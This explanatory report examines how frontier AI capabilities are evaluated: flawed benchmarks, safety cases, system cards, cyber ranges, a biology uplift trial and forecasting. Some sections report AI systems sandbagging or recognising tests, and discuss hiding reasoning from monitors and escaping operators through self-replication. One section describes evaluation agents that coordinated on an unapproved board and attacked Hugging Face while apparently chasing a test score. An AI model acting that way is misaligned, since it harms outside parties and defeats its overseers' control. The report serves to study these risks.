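SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. It contains 500 problems that experts had screened for errors, and companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability for more than a year. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

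OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not specify.

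The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Flaws in the test could have accounted for most of the apparent gap in ability that remained.

The calculation is approximate because some models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning shows that it remembered the software's release notes. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and we can't work out the size of either error from the total.

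OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. Human reviewers identified 249 broken tasks, and a partly automated review found 200. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be undeserved, since OpenAI also found tests that accept incomplete fixes.

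These are among the field's most closely studied tests. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often private, for good reasons, so far fewer people can check them for mistakes.

### Models that recognise the test

Bengio and colleagues report that models can now more often tell a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test may refuse a request it would otherwise fulfil, or perform badly on purpose (sandbagging).

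In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Fine-tuning offers some protection, because a sandbagging model would have to keep failing while its developer trained it on successful examples. Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to resist even this training.

Developers also examine what models write during tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and had a model check them for sandbagging or refusals. The check relies partly on Opus 4.6's visible reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi doubts that a model clever enough to hide its abilities would keep admitting it in text that people can read. Anthropic assumes only that a model is unlikely to sandbag repeatedly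 without ever mentioning it. That seems reasonable for now, but the check would give the least protection against the most capable models.

### What zero successes can rule out

Even a perfect test leaves the problem of chance. Suppose a model has a true success rate of *p* on a task and each run is independent. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The highest success rate compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this expression equal 0.05. For 20 failures, it is about 14%, or one attempt in seven. A model with that success rate would still fail all 20 runs about 5% of the time.

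Retries help the attacker. If the true success rate is only 5%, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The table combines the two calculations. Its last column assumes the highest success rate consistent with the failed runs.

| Failed runs, with no success | Highest compatible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
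|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times per task in each condition, which is normal in this field and enough for comparing averages. But five runs give little evidence about whether a model could ever do a particular task. Running a single task 3,000 times would cost about $30,000 at AISI's average of about $10 a run.

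The formula can make success look too likely or too unlikely, because real attempts are rarely independent. A model may make the same mistake every time. A model that reliably solves one task in 20 and never solves the others has an average success rate of 5%, but 50 attempts at one of the others would all fail. However, an attacker who can choose among many targets needs only one that the model can handle. Failed attempts may also alert the victim, and the attacker has to be able to recognise a success. Retries are therefore most dangerous when the attacker loses little by failing and nobody else notices, as when someone searches a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer.

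### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used them. The simplest kind for AI is the inability argument, which has to hold in any realistic setting, even with every restriction on the model removed. Clymer and colleagues break it into six claims:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has identified ways in which the model or its users could cause the harm.
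2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any model able to carry out those plans could also do.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
5. The model will go on failing them while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful strategies as real attackers and the model itself.

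Goemans and colleagues apply this to cyber attacks. One of their claims is that the model cannot raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag problems, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the evaluators need to know how well real non-experts and apprentices do without the model. They then test the model alone and with people to see whether it could lift a non-expert over that mark.

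They recommend starting with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is a sensible way to save effort, but jaggedness weakens the reasoning, because a model that fails at an easy attack may still manage a hard one.

#### The safety margin

The fifth claim is about the future, so no test can check it directly. People often find better prompts and software after a model's release, so a developer needs a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. For instance, a model that can find a flaw only when someone points it to the right file is still some way from attacking a company unaided. Failing even the easy versions is much better evidence of inability than narrowly failing the hardest. GPT-2, a model from 2019 that struggled to write a coherent page,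 had a very large margin.

ARC-AGI-3 gives an idea of how large the margin may have to be. If its games had measured a dangerous capability, a developer might have thought it safe to set the limit at twice Sol's original score of 13.3%, but two changes to the settings would have taken the same model past that limit. The margin should be larger still for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it if someone finds a better method.

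#### What would defeat the argument

Goemans and colleagues use the word "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the red team never tests for them. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly. Abilities that look harmless in separate tests may be dangerous in combination. New kinds of attack may do damage before anyone monitoring the model can react.

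An argument that depends on several claims is also less certain than any one of them. Goemans and colleagues propose assigning a probability to every claim. If the six claims above were independent and each 95% likely to hold, the whole argument would be only about 74% likely to hold.

Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can be very strong for a weak model but give it their lowest rating for powerful ones. An AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have at least one of the dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer shows that a model has not crossed a series of "red lines". It cautions that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems.

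### System cards in 2026

In a system card, a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* still had a section on biological risks headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, was a level in Anthropic's policy that called for stronger safeguards. These tests were meant to show that the model did not need them.

By February 2026, it had become difficult to show that a dangerous capability was missing. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post about the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic described itself as being in a "gray zone" where it could no longer cleanly rule out that the model had reached the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. The tests had become too easy for the model. On one task, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with experimental software, above the threshold of 100-fold.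 Anthropic's decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and qualitative impressions. In cybersecurity, the model solved nearly every problem on the Cybench benchmark when given 30 attempts, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use existing benchmarks to track progress.

Later system cards rely more on comparisons between models. In May, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 as the reference for overall capability in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. If the stronger model is safe, a weaker one of the same kind probably is too. But any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one, and a model that is no better overall may still be better at one dangerous task. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts the reasoning behind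 the comparison but complains that the autonomy tests are fully saturated and that Anthropic is relying on "vibes".

The threshold for a dangerous capability can also change. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once covered models that could significantly help people make them. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it now covers only models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists, a higher bar. Anthropic calls the change a clarification in its system card and a revision in its policy. A reader who sees that two models are both below the threshold has to check that the threshold is the same for both.

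OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This meant that the evidence no longer supported an inability argument, not that the model had those capabilities.

### Outsiders measure an older gap

Most researchers can test only the models that companies release, and companies have stronger ones. METR is a partial exception, since Anthropic has given it access to unreleased models. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so published results for Astra don't show the limits of what the company has built.

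If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an internal model that is 3.6 months ahead of the best public one has twice its horizon. With a six-month lead, the horizon would be about three times as long. Research also takes time to publish. The newest model in the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues dates from March 2026, and their paper appeared in June.

A test result can go out of date even if the model keeps its name. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed one of the two simulated networks that AISI uses to test cyber attacks and got stuck on the other. Anthropic then supplied a newer version, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as the first model to complete both. A model can also cause harm before outsiders can test it, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

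## Which missing capabilities stand between today's models and serious harm?

A model that fails at part of a harmful project can still be dangerous, because a person may be able to do that part. One view is that a model needs broad competence to be dangerous, since a plan fails if any essential step fails and models have many weak spots. The opposing view is that strength in a few areas is enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person could do what used to take a team of experts. Which view is right depends on which steps a model can't do and how easily someone else can do them.

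### How people fill a model's gaps

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and all of them must succeed. A model manages eight of the steps 95% of the time and the other two only 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the project alone is

0.95<sup>8</sup> × 0.20<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7%. If a person does the two hard steps reliably, only the eight easy ones can go wrong, and the chance rises to 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. The model is no better than before, but the project is now 25 times as likely to succeed. Improving the model at what it already does well would help far less. With the eight easy steps at 99%, its chance alone would still be only 3.7%.

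Human help matters most when a model is jagged, meaning much better at some steps than at others. The table compares a jagged model that averages 80% success across steps with one that has an 80% chance of success at each step.

| | Uneven model (eight steps at 95%, two at 20%) | Even model (ten steps at 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model works alone | 2.7% | 11% |
| A person does two steps (the hardest, for the uneven model) | 66% | 17% |
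| Model gets ten tries at each of those two steps | 53% | 17% |

The uneven model is far more dangerous when it has human help, but an evaluator who tested both models on the whole project without help would conclude that the even model was more dangerous. Retries have almost the same effect as a skilled helper, as long as failed tries don't harm the project and the model can tell when it has succeeded.

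A model's low score on a complete task is reassuring only if the model fails at steps that nobody else can easily do. Otherwise, a person could do those steps for it. Such help can be difficult to provide, because steps are rarely independent and the helper has to know which ones the model gets wrong. People with the right skills may also be scarce or unwilling.

### Cyber attacks

An attacker has to get into a network, move through it to something valuable and finish before the defenders react. Many attacks need only known methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a public-facing application or a remote service, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, which summarises the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

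In April, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was not yet a national security threat because models like Claude Mythos were "not finding new attacks" and only exposed more vulnerabilities (Clarke, *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*). By November he was presenting much the same observation as a warning, saying that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale and pace that was "once unimaginable" (Professional Security, *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*). If attackers can do serious harm by exploiting existing weaknesses, models' failure to find new attacks gives little protection.

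#### The 32-step range

AISI tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

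Small gains in reliability at each step can produce a jump like this. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would double the share of attacks that succeed, from 30% to 60%.

A lack of isolated skills was no longer much of an obstacle by then. Only six of AISI's shorter, self-contained cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Failures on the ranges may therefore come from poor planning over a long attack as much as from weak hacking skills. AISI can't separate the two causes, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

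The Last Ones is an easy target. It has no active defenders, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access.

#### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to take administrative control of the research part. The designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to complete the range in 2026.

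AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs.

| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average | No result |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs | No result |
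| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 runs | No result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly complete | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | No result | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No result | 12 of 12 runs |

Twelve successes in a row imply, at 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is at least 78%. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took a little over five hours.

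The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This weakens Horne's earlier reassurance that AI finds no new attacks, though professional hackers may already use these methods.

The result has limits. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, one Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A network misconfiguration also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI had meant them to break in from outside, so Zero Energy is weak evidence that they could get into a similar network. But getting in is one of the steps a person can do for them, for instance by phishing or buying a stolen password.

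The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. This made it unlike most companies' networks, but not always easier to attack, since real companies have old equipment and employees who make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

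#### What attackers still lack

The largest gap in the published tests is stealth. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to investigate an alert. Haigh warned against taking the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested evasion separately. On individual challenges, Astra scored 100% in attacking networks and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% and 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%.

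Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. This seems at odds with Astra's Critical rating, which is for models that can exploit many hardened systems. A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out an entire attack on a hard target from only a high-level goal, according to OODAloop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated Astra Critical only seven months later.

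Another barrier is access to the model. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. Even Astra's rate would be weak protection by itself, because a determined attacker could rephrase a refused request many times. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and can restrict those that look risky.

A developer's controls don't help once similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without them. The Decoder reports that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on AISI's ranges. If that lag held, an open-weight model would match the September version of Astra around April 2027. The lag is uncertain because it rests on few tests, and AISI has cautioned that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the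 largest recent jumps. Haigh also expects open-weight models to have this capability during 2027, according to Diario TI.

Sceptics have had reasonable complaints about earlier claims. After Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, some argued that it was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the dispute. GPT-5.5's results show that Mythos Preview was not unique, but the capability is hardly less worrying when two companies have it. Zero Energy is also better evidence than a developer's announcement, because a government body designed and ran the test.

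Models with only narrow strengths can probably do serious harm to poorly defended organisations through cyber attacks. Haigh thinks the newest models can perhaps, or even probably, breach some British organisations on their own, though defenders who were watching could detect them. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Disabling a country's power or hospitals would require more, including knowledge of industrial equipment and enough stealth to reach many targets before anyone reacts. The NCSC still expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states, which have skilled people who can supply what the models lack.

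Defenders can use the models too. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, two British pilot schemes have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them, the gap between what a model can do and what a successful attack requires can widen again, even if the model doesn't change.

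### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon requires scientific knowledge, planning, materials and practical laboratory skill. Language models have much of the knowledge, and the best ones outperform experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. But they can't handle equipment, and much of laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words.

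#### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make up for this lack of experience. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

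The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Very few participants succeeded. Four did with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

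Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model because few people had completed any one of the harder tasks. They estimated that a language model makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean the models made people less likely to succeed, to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

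The models helped people make progress more than they helped them finish. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, but many participants failed at later steps. As in the ten-step example, help that improves the chance of success at some steps but leaves the hardest ones almost unchanged does little for the whole project.

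Some of those hard steps were desk work. One task required participants to analyse genetic sequences and order the right materials, and the models often gave them wrong answers. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as the other group's. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less useful, while those without them increasingly believed a model would have helped.

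#### How far the result applies to newer models

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help. There were only nine successes in total, so the main result is compatible with the models having done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%.

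The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Better reasoning and specialised software can help with analysing sequences and choosing materials, so newer models may have closed that part of the gap. They can't have closed the gap in manual skill the same way, although better troubleshooting advice might shorten the practice a beginner needs. No comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by October.

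Hong and colleagues measured how much a model helps novices, so their result can't show how much it helps experts. A beginner working alone is missing many steps, while a trained biologist already has the laboratory skill and may need help with only one or two problems. An uneven model is most useful in the second case. But there are fewer trained biologists, and most people who would want to make such a weapon are probably not among them.

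#### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's current thresholds separate these two situations to some extent. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards as a precaution against help with known weapons. OpenAI also added precautionary safeguards that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology.

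In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. That judgement depends heavily on Anthropic having recently narrowed the threshold, because the same finding might have counted as crossing it under the earlier wording.

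Biology gives some support to the claim that danger needs broad competence, but not all of that competence has to be in the model. Lack of practical skill is still a substantial barrier for beginners, and the only large trial suggests that models lowered it modestly at best in 2025. Anthropic's own finding suggests that a well-equipped team has fewer missing steps. The number of such teams, and whether any wants to cause a catastrophe, may then matter more than the models' remaining weaknesses.

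### Loss of control

A human accomplice could help a model escape its operators permanently, for example by paying for other computers. But in the usual scenario the model acts alone, so its missing capabilities matter more here than in cyber attacks or biology.

#### Self-replication

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from AISI, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, getting the copy to run elsewhere, and keeping it running. The researchers wrote 20 families of tasks and tested five models available at the time.

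The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. This is a rather low bar for an ability that a model would need to use reliably, because a success rate of about 7% per try gives an even chance over ten if the tries are independent. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if they improved in the areas where they still fell short or had human help.

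Models could already rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and get past simple security to copy model weights. They struggled with the identity checks that some companies require and with setting up copies that would survive for long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

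Zero Energy suggests that moderately good network security is now a smaller obstacle to the strongest models, although stealing a very large file from a guarded data centre is a different task from taking over a small company's network. A human accomplice can easily pass an identity check. Long-term survival may be the hardest part for a model acting alone, because it has to handle unexpected problems for weeks, and the people looking for it can change their methods.

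#### Stealth and situational awareness

A model could also act against its operators without leaving their computers, by hiding what it is doing. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, tests two abilities this would require. Five tests measure whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it. Another eleven measure situational awareness, here meaning the ability to work out facts about itself and its surroundings and use them to reach a goal.

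Phuong and colleagues found no worrying level of either ability in any model they tested. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. This inability argument is fairly good for the models of early 2025, because a system that doesn't understand how its operators watch it would find it hard to deceive them in this way.

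The argument doesn't necessarily apply to newer models, which Bengio and colleagues found to be better at recognising tests, one form of situational awareness. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and judged it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Both findings are about what Astra tends to do, so they can't show that it is unable to hide its reasoning. OpenAI also sees a need for audits that don't rely only on reading a model's reasoning.

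Irregular's score of 52% for evasion is some evidence of a remaining gap, but it measures hiding from a security program on someone else's network, which differs from deceiving the model's own developer. Deceiving the developer may be harder because the developer can read the model's reasoning and rerun the model thousands of times. But it may be easier in that the model works inside the developer's systems every day and staff expect it to be there.

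#### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents caused real harm without most of the abilities in these tests. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' cyber skills. ITPro reports that from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test, and gained access to its production database.

METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Mother Jones calls the incident a prominent example of models putting a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted. No one had told the agents to attack the company, and there is no sign that harming it was a goal.

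The systems involved were not broadly competent. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model that summer, did badly at the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 and later failed every run of Zero Energy. The agents in the incident included an unreleased model that was probably stronger, but nothing suggests that it could do most professional work or run a business, and the incident did not require either ability.

OpenAI had unintentionally filled the gaps by supplying computing power, software tools and a reason to look for weaknesses, so the agents never had to earn money, pass an identity check or survive a shutdown. Their number also helped. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded. But the agents shared what they found, so their efforts weren't independent. Sharing may have helped them further, but it could also have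 led many of them to repeat the same mistake.

Four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached outside organisations' systems, according to ITPro. In response to the summer's incidents, NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse called for real-time oversight and said detecting a problem after the fact would not be enough.

The Hugging Face intrusion fell well short of the scenario that worries people most, a lasting loss of control. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them. A lasting loss of control still seems to require broad competence, including the ability to obtain resources and keep running while people search for the system. Automated AI research could produce those abilities sooner, but that is a forecast, whereas the intrusion needed only abilities that existed in July.

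AI agents' dependence on their developer's computers helps limit harm only if the developer notices what they are doing in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

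## How do forecasters turn a gap into a date?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used abilities that existed in July 2026. A lasting loss of control, or AI research that no longer needs people, would require abilities that models still lack, so planning for either means estimating when those abilities will arrive. Forecasters make these estimates by extending a trend, adding up the time each remaining gap will take to close, modelling progress as a function of computing power, or collecting many people's judgements. All of these methods involve guesswork, but at different points.

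### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation needs three inputs: the present time horizon, the horizon that the milestone requires, and the doubling time.

time needed = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(required horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. One possible milestone is a model that can complete tasks of one work-month, or about 167 hours. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more at 50% success and about 3.1 hours at 80%. Going from 16 hours to 167 requires a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. That takes 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven.

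The 50% figure is already out of date. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, and Faisal reports that the best models managed tasks about 40 hours long.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to reach 167 hours | Time if it doubles every 3.6 months | Time if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success (May 2026) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours at 50% success (November 2026) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
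| 3.1 hours at 80% success (May 2026) | 5.8 | 21 months | 40 months |

Using the May figures for both, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds nine months on the fast trend and 16 on the slow one. The forecast also depends on the starting date. METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, and OpenAI released Astra in September. Counting seven months from that release gives April 2027, while counting from the November study's publication gives the end of June.

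The starting horizon is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom. Even on the fast trend, someone who starts from 5 hours will predict a date 13 months later than someone who starts from 66. The range was so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

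The required horizon is even harder to determine, and is the weakest part of the method. A work-month is a convenient round number, but nobody has shown that a model with that horizon could replace a research team. If the true requirement is a work-year of 2,000 hours, the fast trend takes 20 months from November instead of seven. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, whose AI Futures Model originally relied on the time horizon, concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that perhaps no finite horizon is enough for the milestone they care about. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are so artificial.

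#### The shape of the curve

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date). METR also considered a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, but saw no sign of levelling off. When the data cover only the rising part of such a curve, small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling.

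Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, which they call superexponential growth. The usual argument is that a model that can already complete a one-year project may need few new skills to complete a two-year one. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take about 23 months, compared with 36 at a constant pace. Any number of doublings would take less than 36 months in total, so the horizon would pass any given length within three years. Forecasters who disagree slightly about whether doublings are speeding up can therefore give very different dates, especially when the gap is large.

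### Why the published doubling times differ

Forecasters who use METR's data can choose among doubling times from under three months to about seven months. Most of that spread appears in Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 revision of its tests. METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the doubling time over three periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
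|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The starting year makes the biggest difference. A line through all the models since 2019 includes the slow early years, when horizons grew from seconds to minutes. A line that starts in 2024 describes the present better if the trend really changed that year, but it rests on fewer models, so one or two unusually strong releases can change its slope. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR suspected a faster trend from the beginning but at first had only six data points.

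The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. On the new tasks, METR's horizon estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The estimated horizon therefore grew 91-fold between those two models instead of 54-fold, which adds most of a doubling over the same period, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also switched to different software for running the tests, but this made hardly any difference on the new tasks.

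METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, but it may not account for other sources of error. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them, and the rest had estimates. If the estimates for long tasks are too high, recent models look better than they are and the doubling time looks too short.

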